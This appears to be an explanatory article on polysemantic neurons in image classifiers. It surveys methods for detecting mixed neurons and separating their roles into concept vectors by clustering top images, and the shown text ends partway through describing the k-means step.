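# Separating the mixed roles of neurons in image classifiers with concept vectors

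## Neurons, directions and mixed responses in image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network has several layers between the pixels and the scores, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these intermediate numbers represent. They usually start with single neurons. They find out what makes a neuron respond, give it a name such as "dog head" or "wheel", and use these names to describe the network's behaviour.

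Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are hard to interpret individually. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, any single name for it is at best half right, and a score for how much it contributed to a prediction doesn't show which of the two responses mattered. One remedy is to look for combinations of neurons, with each combination representing one thing.

### Neurons and activation vectors

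In a convolutional layer, a neuron is a small template of weights that slides over the output of the preceding layer. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The result is a grid of activations that shows where the template matched. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, uses "neuron" for each element of such a grid as well as for the units of fully connected layers, but work on concept vectors usually counts the whole grid, or channel, as one neuron because one set of weights produces all of it.

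A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its blocks combine attention, which moves information between tokens, with a feed-forward module that processes each token separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward module. Each one takes a weighted sum of a token's numbers and applies an activation function, so it has one activation per token, much as a convolutional neuron has one per location.

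The activations of all d neurons in a layer form an activation vector. A convolutional layer yields a separate vector for every location, and many methods need a single vector for the whole image. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, obtain it by global average pooling: for each neuron they take the mean of its grid,

φₖ(x) = (1 / HW) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(x)ᵢⱼ,

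where Aₖ(x) is the H-by-W grid of neuron k on image x. In the late layer of the Inception V3 classifier that they studied, this gives 2,048 numbers per image. Averaging discards position and blends whatever the picture contains, so that a dog on the left and a car on the right end up in the same vector. Other researchers keep the whole grid and string it out into one very long vector, or take the vector at a single location.

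### How top images give a neuron its name

The simplest way to characterise a neuron, as Räuker and colleagues note, is to search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most. A person looks at these images and names the neuron after what they have in common. The name depends on the dataset, because a neuron that responds to something absent from the images will get a wrong name or none.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tried to make this practice measurable. They assembled Broden, a dataset in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarged its activation grid to the size of the image, and marked the regions above the threshold. They then scored the overlap between those regions and the regions for each concept by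 intersection over union, the area that the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04, a lenient cutoff.

To check the labels, the team showed raters 15 images with the patches that most strongly activated a neuron highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The network was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, conv5, raters agreed with an earlier human-written label for 194 of 256 neurons. For those 194 neurons, they accepted the automatic label 71% of the time, while a second group of raters accepted the human-written label 91% of the time.

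Although a neuron can pass the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only its top-ranked label. Newer procedures also keep one label per neuron. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe one that writes captions for a neuron's top images, generates a new picture from each caption, and keeps only the caption whose picture activates the neuron most, which leaves out one role of a neuron that has two.

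### Mixed neurons

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Their evidence that the neuron isn't detecting a visual property common to all three comes from feature visualisation, in which an optimiser builds an image from scratch to activate the neuron strongly. The resulting images contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common shape or texture.

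A neuron can have varied top images and still represent a single concept. In the same network, a dog-head neuron responds to heads facing left or right, which earlier layers detect separately before the network combines them. Olah and colleagues call such neurons multifaceted and reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated things.

Mixed neurons are a particular problem for tracing how a network computes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine these one at a time.

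### Directions, projections and cosine similarity

If single neurons are the wrong unit, a natural generalisation is a weighted combination of them. The weights form a direction, a vector v with one entry per neuron, usually scaled to length 1. A single neuron is the special case where v has weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all others.

Two quantities measure how well an activation vector a agrees with a direction v. The projection is the sum of products a · v = Σₖ aₖvₖ and corresponds to the activation of a single neuron. Cosine similarity divides this sum by the lengths of both vectors, a · v / (‖a‖ ‖v‖), and lies between −1 and 1. For example, if an image produces activations (3, 4) in a layer with two neurons, the projection along the first neuron is 3 and the cosine similarity is 0.6, while along the direction (0.6, 0.8) the projection is 5 and the cosine similarity is 1. Doubling both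 activations doubles the projections but leaves the cosine similarities unchanged. Ranking images by projection therefore favours those that activate the layer strongly, whereas ranking by cosine similarity favours those whose pattern of activations fits the direction, even if the activations are weak.

### Why neurons might mix

Most explanations of mixed responses start from the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Under this assumption, a neuron's responses can become mixed in at least two ways.

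One cause of mixed responses is misalignment between features and neurons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and two features, with the feature directions at right angles to each other. If these directions coincide with the neurons, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but no information is lost, since rotating back restores the original code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that mixed responses depend on the choice of axes and are not by themselves evidence that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

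The other is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions, but this causes some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

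*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small ReLU networks can store more features than they have dimensions. The networks had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

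A smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows how two features can share one number and still be recovered. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and let h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. This reading fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p², so recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer. It requires a nonlinear readout, because the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, whatever the value of p. Projecting onto a direction is also linear, so a weak result along some direction is poor evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

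The evidence from real classifiers is less direct. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in mixed4c, a layer of InceptionV1, that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally clean car neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The researchers think this frees neurons for other uses, while a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

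Researchers have observed neurons responding to unrelated things and have demonstrated superposition in toy networks, but it is still a hypothesis that superposition explains the mixed neurons in trained image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and Olah and colleagues offered their broader claims about features and circuits as speculation. Shi and colleagues also discuss incidental mixing, which can arise by chance from a network's random starting weights even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The cause matters in practice because, if misalignment were the only one, a suitable rotation would fully separate the mixed roles, giving one clean direction per neuron. Under superposition there are more directions than neurons, so the directions overlap and even a correct one picks up some interference from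 others.

### Why the neuron is still a sensible place to start

Neurons are still not arbitrary directions, because an activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so singles out the neurons' own directions. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of directions a privileged basis. In other representations, the axes carry no meaning. For example, one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a table of word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different axes. Elhage and colleagues count convolutional neurons and the feed-forward neurons of transformers as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream, the running sum that passes from one transformer block to the next, as lacking one. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment in which activation functions were made to single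 out a different set of directions, and activations then clustered around those.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but it doesn't determine how closely they do. The classic test is a rotation experiment in *Network Dissection*. Earlier work had found single neurons no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. If that were right, randomly rotating a layer should change which concepts its axes match but leave the number of matched concepts about the same.

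Bau and colleagues studied the 256 conv5 neurons of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories. They drew a rotation matrix Q uniformly at random from all rotations of 256-dimensional space and replaced each activation vector f(x) with Qf(x), so that every new axis was a random mixture of all the old neurons. They then counted unique detectors, the number of distinct Broden concepts that matched at least one axis. The rotated layer had 80% fewer than the original. Partial rotations, with Q raised to a power α between 0 and 1, lowered the count more as α grew. The rotation removed no information from the layer, because the rest of the network can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q.

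The result is good evidence that the neurons in this layer match human concepts far better than random directions do. It is weaker evidence about mixed neurons, because a neuron with two roles still counts as a detector if one of them matches a Broden label. The experiment also compared neurons only with random directions, not with the best directions available. In another experiment, the same team tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet to 768 neurons and found many more detectors, as one would expect if neurons had been scarce. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added no significant number of new concepts.

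*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), a rotation test on language models, included the comparison that the 2017 experiment lacked. It measured how well a model's individual axes match those of other models, and human brain responses, as the axes rotate. In essentially every comparison, the native axes matched better than a random rotation and worse than the best possible alignment. The study concerns text rather than images, but its result is consistent with the AlexNet findings, in which neurons are informative starting points from which it may be possible to find better directions.

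### Finding a direction for a named concept

One established way to find such a direction from examples is the concept activation vector, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For the concept "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activation vectors at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface w · a + b = 0, where a is an activation vector. The concept activation vector is w, which is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the striped side. For convolutional layers, the team flattened the whole grid of activations into one vector without pooling it.

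The method does not require retraining the network, and some of the experiments used only 30 images per concept, but somebody must first choose the concept and gather images that show it. The choice of images also affects the vector. When Kim and colleagues ranked images of stripes by cosine similarity to a vector for "CEO", the first three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. Even randomly chosen images yield a vector. To guard against such meaningless results, the team repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on a class was consistent across the runs.

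This method is awkward for the cat-and-car neuron. An analyst who already suspects that the neuron responds to cat legs can collect pictures of them, but can't use the method to discover that role in the first place.

### An early attempt to show a neuron's several roles

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, observed that ordinary feature visualisation tends to jumble the different kinds of image that excite a neuron into one picture, and they proposed making a separate picture for each kind. For an output neuron of an AlexNet-like classifier, they took the roughly 1,300 training images of its class and recorded 4,096 activations for each in a late layer. They reduced these to 50 numbers per image with principal component analysis, then to a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. They used k-means to divide the map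 into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and started feature visualisation from the blurry result. For the "grocery store" neuron, this produced separate pictures of rows of produce, a cashier scene and a shop front seen from the car park.

For hidden neurons, the input was the 2% of a 50,000-image validation set that activated the neuron most, about 1,000 images or patches. The pictures for different clusters hardly differed in the first two layers but became steadily more varied from the third layer on. One neuron in a fully connected layer seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top 15 images also included whales and sharks. It might be a mixed neuron, or it might have the single role of "something underwater". Nguyen and colleagues tried two further visualisation techniques but could not tell which.

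They chose the number of clusters by hand and left the true number of facets as an open question. Counting the distinct pictures doesn't give that number, because optimisation starting from a photocopier and from a truck sometimes produced the same yellow dog. The method also outputs only pictures, not a direction onto which new images could be projected. O'Mahony and colleagues later obtained such directions by averaging the activation vectors within clusters of a neuron's top images. Sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite activation vectors as combinations of a few learned directions, instead find directions across a whole layer without starting from any one neuron.

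## How to tell whether a neuron is mixed

Before separating a neuron's roles, a researcher has to decide whether it has more than one. Looking at the top images is enough for the clearest cases, but it takes too long for a layer with 2,048 neurons, and people may disagree about less obvious cases. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one neuron that responds only to lamps and another that responds to people in some images and to a bracket in others. According to the same paper, the two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart because several concepts can fall under one broader concept. The turtle-and-diver neuron from the previous section is an example.

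Researchers have proposed several numerical tests. The simplest needs only the top images and a second network to compare them. Others also need class labels, the activations of the preceding layer, or a comparison with randomised data.

### Distances between top images

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) judge a neuron's top images with CLIP, a model meant to place images and texts with similar content close together in one shared space. They studied the layer just before the class scores in three ResNets, a family of convolutional classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet images with the highest activations and cropped each one to the part that contributed to the activation. They found this part with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an activation back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They then smoothed the resulting map and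 cropped away the surroundings where it fell below 1% of its maximum. Without cropping, a neuron that responds to one small object could look mixed because the backgrounds differ.

Let eᵢ be the CLIP embedding of cropped image i, meaning its list of coordinates in the shared space. The distance between two images is

Dᵢⱼ = ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖.

The team then used k-means to sort the embeddings into two clusters and computed two averages:

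ρ_intra = mean of Dᵢⱼ over pairs in the same cluster,

ρ_inter = mean of Dᵢⱼ over pairs in different clusters.

The difference ρ_inter − ρ_intra is the neuron's separation score, and a large value suggests two roles. One ResNet-50 neuron that the team identified as mixed responds to lipsticks and boars. Another responds to white spots, which occur on dark round objects in some images and on bird wings in others, so its two groups are more closely related. Neuron 1498 responds to lines and neuron 712 to coral-like structures, and each seems to have a single role.

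The score has no natural cutoff, because k-means returns two clusters even when the data contain none. Suppose the embeddings were spread evenly along a line of length 1 and split in the middle. Points in the same half would be 1/6 apart on average and points in different halves 1/2 apart, so the score would be 1/3 even though the data have no gap. The effect is weaker in many dimensions, but a positive score alone is still poor evidence of mixing. In ResNet-50, splitting the images brought some improvement for most neurons, and Dreyer and colleagues treated only the larger improvements as signs of a mixed neuron.

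A neuron with three roles can score lower than one with two. Suppose that all roles are equally common, that two images of the same role are typically a distance a apart, and that two images of different roles are b apart. With two roles, k-means can recover both, and the score is b − a. With three, it has to put two roles into one cluster. About two fifths of the pairs within clusters then join images of different roles, so

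ρ_intra = (3a + 2b) / 5,

and the score drops to 3(b − a)/5. The third role has lowered the score by 40%, although the roles are just as distinct as before.

Neuron 1177 in ResNet-50 fits this pattern. Its top images are far apart overall, but splitting them into two clusters hardly reduces the distances, which Dreyer and colleagues attribute to the neuron's three apparent roles. A researcher who ranked neurons by separation alone could overlook it. To help catch such neurons, researchers can also record the average distance over all pairs and try three or more clusters when this average is high and the separation is low. A single abstract concept with varied examples can produce the same combination, so someone still has to look at the images.

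CLIP can also group images differently from the network being studied. Neuron 271 has dog ears and toy windmills among its top images, and Dreyer and colleagues think it responds to the triangular shape they share. CLIP places dogs far from windmills, which makes the neuron look mixed. Similarly, Neuron 1032 seems to respond to lines spreading out from a centre, but CLIP groups its images by the objects in them. CLIP could also group features that the network separates. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out that a zebra's stripes and those of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning but may be very different features for a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

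This later work also contains a revised score. It again sorts the embeddings of a neuron's top images into two clusters, but then adds up the embeddings in each cluster to get two vectors, s₁ and s₂, and uses

1 − cos(s₁, s₂),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The team recruited more than 218 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check this and related measures, and reports correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. An alternative based on how much clustering increases the similarity within each group, an idea close to the 2024 score, agreed less well with the participants. The study is a good reason to prefer the newer formula for predicting how mixed a neuron looks to people. It can't settle cases like neuron 271, where people may also see dogs and windmills and miss the triangles. The new formula still uses two clusters, so three roles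 remain a problem.

### Comparing what drives a neuron for two classes

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares how the network produces a neuron's activation for different classes, without using an outside judge. The test first finds neurons that matter to at least two classes, then checks whether those classes activate each neuron through the same inputs.

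To measure how much neuron c matters to class t on image x, they multiply its activation at each location by the gradient of the class score, which is the rate at which the score changes with that activation, and add up the products. They divide the result by the total for all neurons in the layer to get the neuron's share, r(x). The neuron is relevant to the class if

(1 / |Xₜ|) Σₓ [r(x) > 0.03] > 0.75,

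where Xₜ is the set of training images of class t and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. In words, the neuron must account for more than 3% of the class score's total attribution in more than 75% of the images. This is demanding for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, where an equal division among 2,048 neurons would give each about 0.05%.

A neuron may be relevant to two classes because they share a concept, as two dog breeds do. Hesse and colleagues reason that a shared concept should depend on the same neurons in the preceding layer, while unrelated concepts should depend on different ones. For each class, they therefore compute an average relevance vector. Its entry for preceding neuron i is

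ARVₜ,ᵢ = (1 / |Xₜ|) Σₓ Aᵢ(x),

where Aᵢ(x) is the attribution of neuron c's activation to neuron i on image x, again calculated as activation times gradient and added up over locations. The neuron counts as mixed for classes t₁ and t₂ if it is relevant to both and the cosine similarity between ARVₜ₁ and ARVₜ₂ is below 0.5.

Neuron 1660 of ResNet-50 is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The image patches that activate it most strongly include both clocks and cauliflowers. Its average relevance vectors for the two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.47, so it narrowly passes, but a cutoff of 0.45 would have excluded it.

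The team picked all three thresholds by hand. To choose 0.5, they used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, where two dog breeds are close together and a clock and a cauliflower are far apart. For every pair of classes that share a relevant neuron, they plotted the WordNet similarity of the classes against the cosine similarity of their relevance vectors. Below a cosine of 0.5, almost all pairs had very low WordNet similarity. This suggests that the test seldom mistakes a concept shared by related classes for two concepts. But the team chose the cutoff from this same plot, so the plot can't independently confirm it, and it doesn't measure how many mixed neurons lie above the cutoff. WordNet also groups things by kind rather than appearance, so the check couldn't catch the test mistaking a neuron that detects triangles in both dogs and windmills for a mixed one.

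Because the test compares classes in pairs, a third role doesn't blur the result as it does in a two-way split. If three unrelated classes activate a neuron through different inputs, all three cosines will be low. The test's main weakness is that it relies on class labels. It could identify the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts as mixed because of cats and cars, but it couldn't separate the faces from the legs. Both occur in images of the same classes, so the averaging would blend them. The test also can't find a role that contributes a little to many classes without reaching 3% in any of them. Hesse and colleagues expect their class-based definition to work better in later layers, where concepts are closer to the classes, and they tested it only on the last convolutional layer.

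### The Polysemanticity Index

Among 2,048 neurons, some will have top images that fall into neat groups by chance. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to account for this by comparing each neuron with randomised data. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and, for each neuron, collected the 50 most strongly activating patches from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. They then embedded the patches with CLIP and calculated three scores.

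The geometric score S measures how well the patches form clusters. For each patch, let a be the mean distance to the other patches in its cluster and b the mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 for a patch deep inside a well-separated cluster and negative for one that lies closer to another cluster. Gupta and Kumar run k-means with two, three, four and five clusters, keep the number with the highest average silhouette, and use this average as S. Neurons with three roles are therefore less of a difficulty than with a fixed two-way split.

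The class score Q measures how far the clusters agree with the class labels of the images. It is the normalised mutual information,

Q = 2 I(y; l) / (H(y) + H(l)),

where y are the class labels, l the cluster assignments, I the information that they share, and H the entropy of each, a measure of its variety. Q is 0 if clusters and classes are independent and 1 if they correspond perfectly.

To compute the third score, D, Gupta and Kumar average the embeddings in each cluster and compare the result with 1,602 text prompts, which name 200 classes and 67 general concepts in six phrasings each. D is the similarity of the best-matching prompt minus that of the second-best, averaged over all clusters.

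To calibrate a score, they recalculate it on 20 randomised versions of the data, find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results, and convert the original score X into

X̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = (X − μ) / σ.

A score at chance level becomes 0.5 and a score far above chance approaches 1. The Polysemanticity Index is the product Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂, so it should be high only if all three scores are high. A neuron at chance on all three gets 0.125.

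#### Problems with the three scores

The calibration of S can't work as described. To randomise the embeddings, Gupta and Kumar multiply all of them by a random rotation matrix R. But a rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged, since

(Rzᵢ) · (Rzⱼ) = zᵢᵀRᵀRzⱼ = zᵢ · zⱼ.

The silhouette depends only on distances, which the rotation preserves, so any given clustering has the same silhouette before and after. The silhouettes can differ only if k-means finds different clusters from different random starting points. Otherwise, μ equals S, z is 0, and Ŝ is 0.5 for every neuron, however well its patches cluster. A usable comparison would have to destroy the clusters, for example by drawing points from a single cloud with the same mean and spread as the real embeddings.

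The published results don't match the described procedure either. They include the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null case (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ŝ alone has an AUROC of 1.000 in layer4, the last stage of the network, and 0.960 in layer3, the stage before it. If the null cases were rotated embeddings, both values should have been about 0.5. Either the experiment used a different kind of randomisation, or the figures have some other error. For the full index in layer4, the running text gives an AUROC of 0.599, barely above chance, while the table gives 0.987, almost perfect. The introduction has "approximately 0.99", so 0.599 may be a slip. Even 0.987 would only show that real neurons differ from randomised data, which is also true of single-concept neurons.

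The other two scores have sounder comparisons but don't quite measure mixing. For Q, Gupta and Kumar shuffle the cluster assignments, which is a reasonable way to find the agreement expected by chance. However, CLIP tends to group images by the objects they contain, so the clusters are likely to agree with the classes for any neuron whose top images come from several classes, including one that detects triangles on dogs and windmills. D is high when clusters each have one clearly best name, but the formula doesn't compare names across clusters, so two clusters of dog faces could both match "dog" best and still produce a high D. If the comparison runs over all 1,602 prompts separately, the best and second-best may be two phrasings of the same concept, which would make D small even for a clear cluster.

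#### Results in ResNet-50

Gupta and Kumar found higher values in layer4 than in layer3, with the layer4 median above the 75th percentile of layer3. They conclude that mixing increases with depth, but there may be a simpler explanation. They describe the top-scoring neurons in layer3 as responding to textures and simple patterns such as fur and latticework, and those in layer4 as responding to whole objects and parts such as dog faces and car wheels. Objects agree better with class labels and are easier to name, so Q and D could rise with depth even if the proportion of mixed neurons stayed the same.

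The ranking of neurons is also unstable. When the researchers used 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, the rank correlation with the original ranking was only about 0.42, and with 10 patches it was 0.21. When they recomputed D for 200 neurons with a different CLIP text encoder, the new scores had a correlation of about 0.21 with the original ones. A list of the most mixed neurons would therefore change considerably with the choice of encoder. The researchers acknowledge that distinctness depends on the model that supplies the names.

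#### Patch swaps

Gupta and Kumar tested whether the patches in a cluster cause the neuron to activate, using ten high-scoring neurons in layer4. They replaced the patch that most activated a neuron in an image and measured the change in activation at that location. A patch from the same cluster increased the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from another of the neuron's clusters reduced it significantly, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron. Putting a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image left the activation at the original location almost unchanged. The effect of the same-cluster swap differed significantly from that of each control (p < 0.05).

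Intervening on the image gives stronger evidence than observing which images activate a neuron, and the experiment shows that the content of the patch matters. But the reduction after a swap between clusters is puzzling if these neurons are mixed. All the clusters consist of the neuron's own top patches, so a patch from either role should activate it strongly. The result might mean that a patch activates the neuron only in a suitable setting, or that one cluster activates it much more than the other. The experiment also had no low-scoring neurons for comparison, so it can't show that the index distinguishes mixed neurons from others.

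### How common mixed neurons are

O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), who introduced concept vectors from clusters of top images, found some mixing in most of the neurons they analysed in Mixed_7b, a late layer of Inception V3. They don't state how many neurons this was. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 became much more coherent after a two-way split. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for DINOv2, a vision transformer used as a general-purpose image encoder. In one configuration, its method found more than one cluster for 673 of the 768 units in the final layer, or 88%.

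| Study | Units | Evidence for each unit | What the clusters are based on | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Unstated number from Mixed_7b, Inception V3 | 100 whole images | Activation vectors of the same layer | Most |
| Dreyer and colleagues (2024) | 2,048, penultimate layer of ResNet-50 | 100 cropped images | CLIP embeddings | A few hundred |
| Bağcı and colleagues | 768, final layer of DINOv2 | Strongest token activations | Contributions from the preceding layer | 673 |

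Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a separate role. O'Mahony and colleagues merge clusters until they are further apart than a chosen distance, which they set to 15 in their main experiments. Their neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. At distances between about 14 and 17, it has two clusters, one for scuba divers and one for general scenes such as coral. Above 17, it has only one cluster. Neuron 35, which responds to apples and sports scenes, has two clusters from about 16 to 28. At 15 it has a third, made up of three images with a net-like pattern, but the method doesn't count this as a role because it discards clusters with fewer than five images. The neurons counted as having "some degree of mixing" therefore include some whose roles many people would regard as one.

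The result also depends on how the images are compared. O'Mahony and colleagues compare the whole layer's activations on whole images, so two images can fall into different clusters because of background differences that are irrelevant to the neuron. The ResNet-50 study reduces this problem by cropping the images, but its results then depend on how similarity is measured with CLIP. Bağcı and colleagues cluster by the inputs that drive a unit, but different inputs can produce a high activation even when a person would see only one concept. They describe single-concept behaviour as inherently hard to measure and use several imperfect measures of it.

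The choice of layer probably also contributes to the high figure for DINOv2. Its 768 units are the outputs of a feed-forward module, after the projection that combines the 3,072 hidden neurons. No activation function acts on these outputs, so they lack the privileged basis of the hidden neurons. Mixing in 88% of them is therefore less surprising than it would be in a ReLU layer of a convolutional network. In the SemanticLens study, Dreyer and colleagues also measured more mixing in vision transformers than in ResNets and suggested the lack of ReLUs as a reason.

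The evidence on layer width is inconsistent. The SemanticLens study found more mixing in ResNet18, which has a narrow final layer, as one would expect if concepts compete for too few neurons. The earlier 2024 study, which used a different score, found smaller gains from splitting in ResNet-34, which has 512 neurons in its penultimate layer, than in ResNet-101, which has 2,048. That study suggested that ResNet-34 might be less mixed but left comparing architectures to future work. The two results give little support to any general rule about width, though they don't directly contradict each other because they concern different networks.

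Finally, the estimates depend on how many of a neuron's strongest activations researchers examine. With only the top 100 images, a role that activates the neuron moderately may not appear. In their main experiments, Bağcı and colleagues used the 400,000 strongest activations of each unit, from a sample with two tokens per ImageNet training image. This is roughly a sixth of the sample, enough to include many weaker responses. Some of these may reflect real roles that a shorter list would miss, and others may be incidental.

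The ResNet-50 study also shows how much visual inspection can differ from a score. Dreyer and colleagues drew five neurons at random and considered three mixed. If 300 of the 2,048 neurons were mixed, a draw of five would contain three or more only about once in 40 attempts. Five neurons are too few for an estimate, but the result suggests that "a few hundred" includes only the neurons with two clearly separated groups. One of the three, neuron 141, seems to have three roles, and a two-way split understates mixing in such neurons.

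## Finding concept vectors by clustering a neuron's top images

When a neuron seems to have mixed roles, the next step is to find a separate direction for each one. In June 2023, at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR, O'Mahony and colleagues presented a method that needs little more than standard clustering software. It groups a neuron's top images by the similarity of their activation vectors and averages the vectors in each group. Unlike concept activation vectors, this method doesn't require anyone to name a concept or collect examples of it in advance.

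The researchers offered the method as a proof of concept and tested it on one network, an Inception V3 already trained on ImageNet. They chose Mixed_7b, a layer near the end with 2,048 neurons, because they expected to find complex concepts there. To save computation, they used only 130 random images from each class, or about 130,000 in total.

### Collecting the top images

The researcher first runs every image x through the network and calculates its pooled activation vector φ(x), which lists each neuron's average activation over the image. These vectors form a table with one row per image and one column for each of the 2,048 neurons. For neuron n, the researcher sorts the rows by column n and keeps the 100 images with the highest values.

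Column n only determines which images are selected. The later steps use all 2,048 columns, because the neuron's own activation can't separate its roles. For example, a neuron might respond equally strongly to apples and sports, but images of the two activate many other neurons differently.

Average pooling favours things that fill the image. The grid in Mixed_7b has 8 by 8 locations, so a small object that produces an activation of 8 at one location and 0 elsewhere averages 0.125. A texture that produces an activation of 0.5 everywhere averages 0.5 and ranks higher. Dreyer and colleagues instead ranked images by the highest activation at any location, which gives small objects a better chance of ranking highly.

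The top 100 are also less than 0.1% of the images, so the method can miss anything that activates the neuron only moderately. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, position indicated the shape, with squares, for example, on the left. The six images that most activated the output neuron for "square" were all large squares, with no apparent preference for the left. Among six random images with an output near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, and some showed squares elsewhere. The link between squares and the left side was visible only at these moderate activations. The example shows that a neuron's top images can suggest a single concept even when its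 other responses don't, but six images from a toy problem can't show how often this happens in hidden neurons.

### Sorting the images into clusters

The researcher then compares the 100 images with one another using the Euclidean distance between their activation vectors,

dᵢⱼ = ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖.

O'Mahony and colleagues chose this distance because earlier work had found it a good predictor of how similar two images look to people. The distance depends on the strength of the activations as well as their pattern. For example, in a layer with two neurons, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction but are 5 apart. Two images of the same thing can therefore end up in different clusters if one activates the layer much more strongly.

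The number of roles is unknown at this stage, which rules out starting with k-means, since k-means needs the number of clusters as an input. The team used agglomerative clustering instead. It starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left. Ward linkage, the rule they used for choosing the next pair, picks the merger that least increases the total squared distance between images and the centres of their clusters. If clusters A and B have centres m_A and m_B and contain |A| and |B| images, the increase is

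(|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|)) ‖m_A − m_B‖².

A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the mergers, and the height of each join shows how far apart the two clusters were. The researcher sets a distance threshold, d_max, and undoes every merger above it, which leaves C clusters. Scikit-learn's *AgglomerativeClustering*, a widely used implementation, requires the user to leave the number of clusters unset when giving a threshold. With Ward linkage, it accepts only Euclidean distances.

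The team's next step was to run k-means on the same activation vectors, with C as the number of clusters. K-means looks for groups that minimise

Σⱼ Σ_{i in cluster j} ‖φ(xᵢ) − mⱼ‖²,

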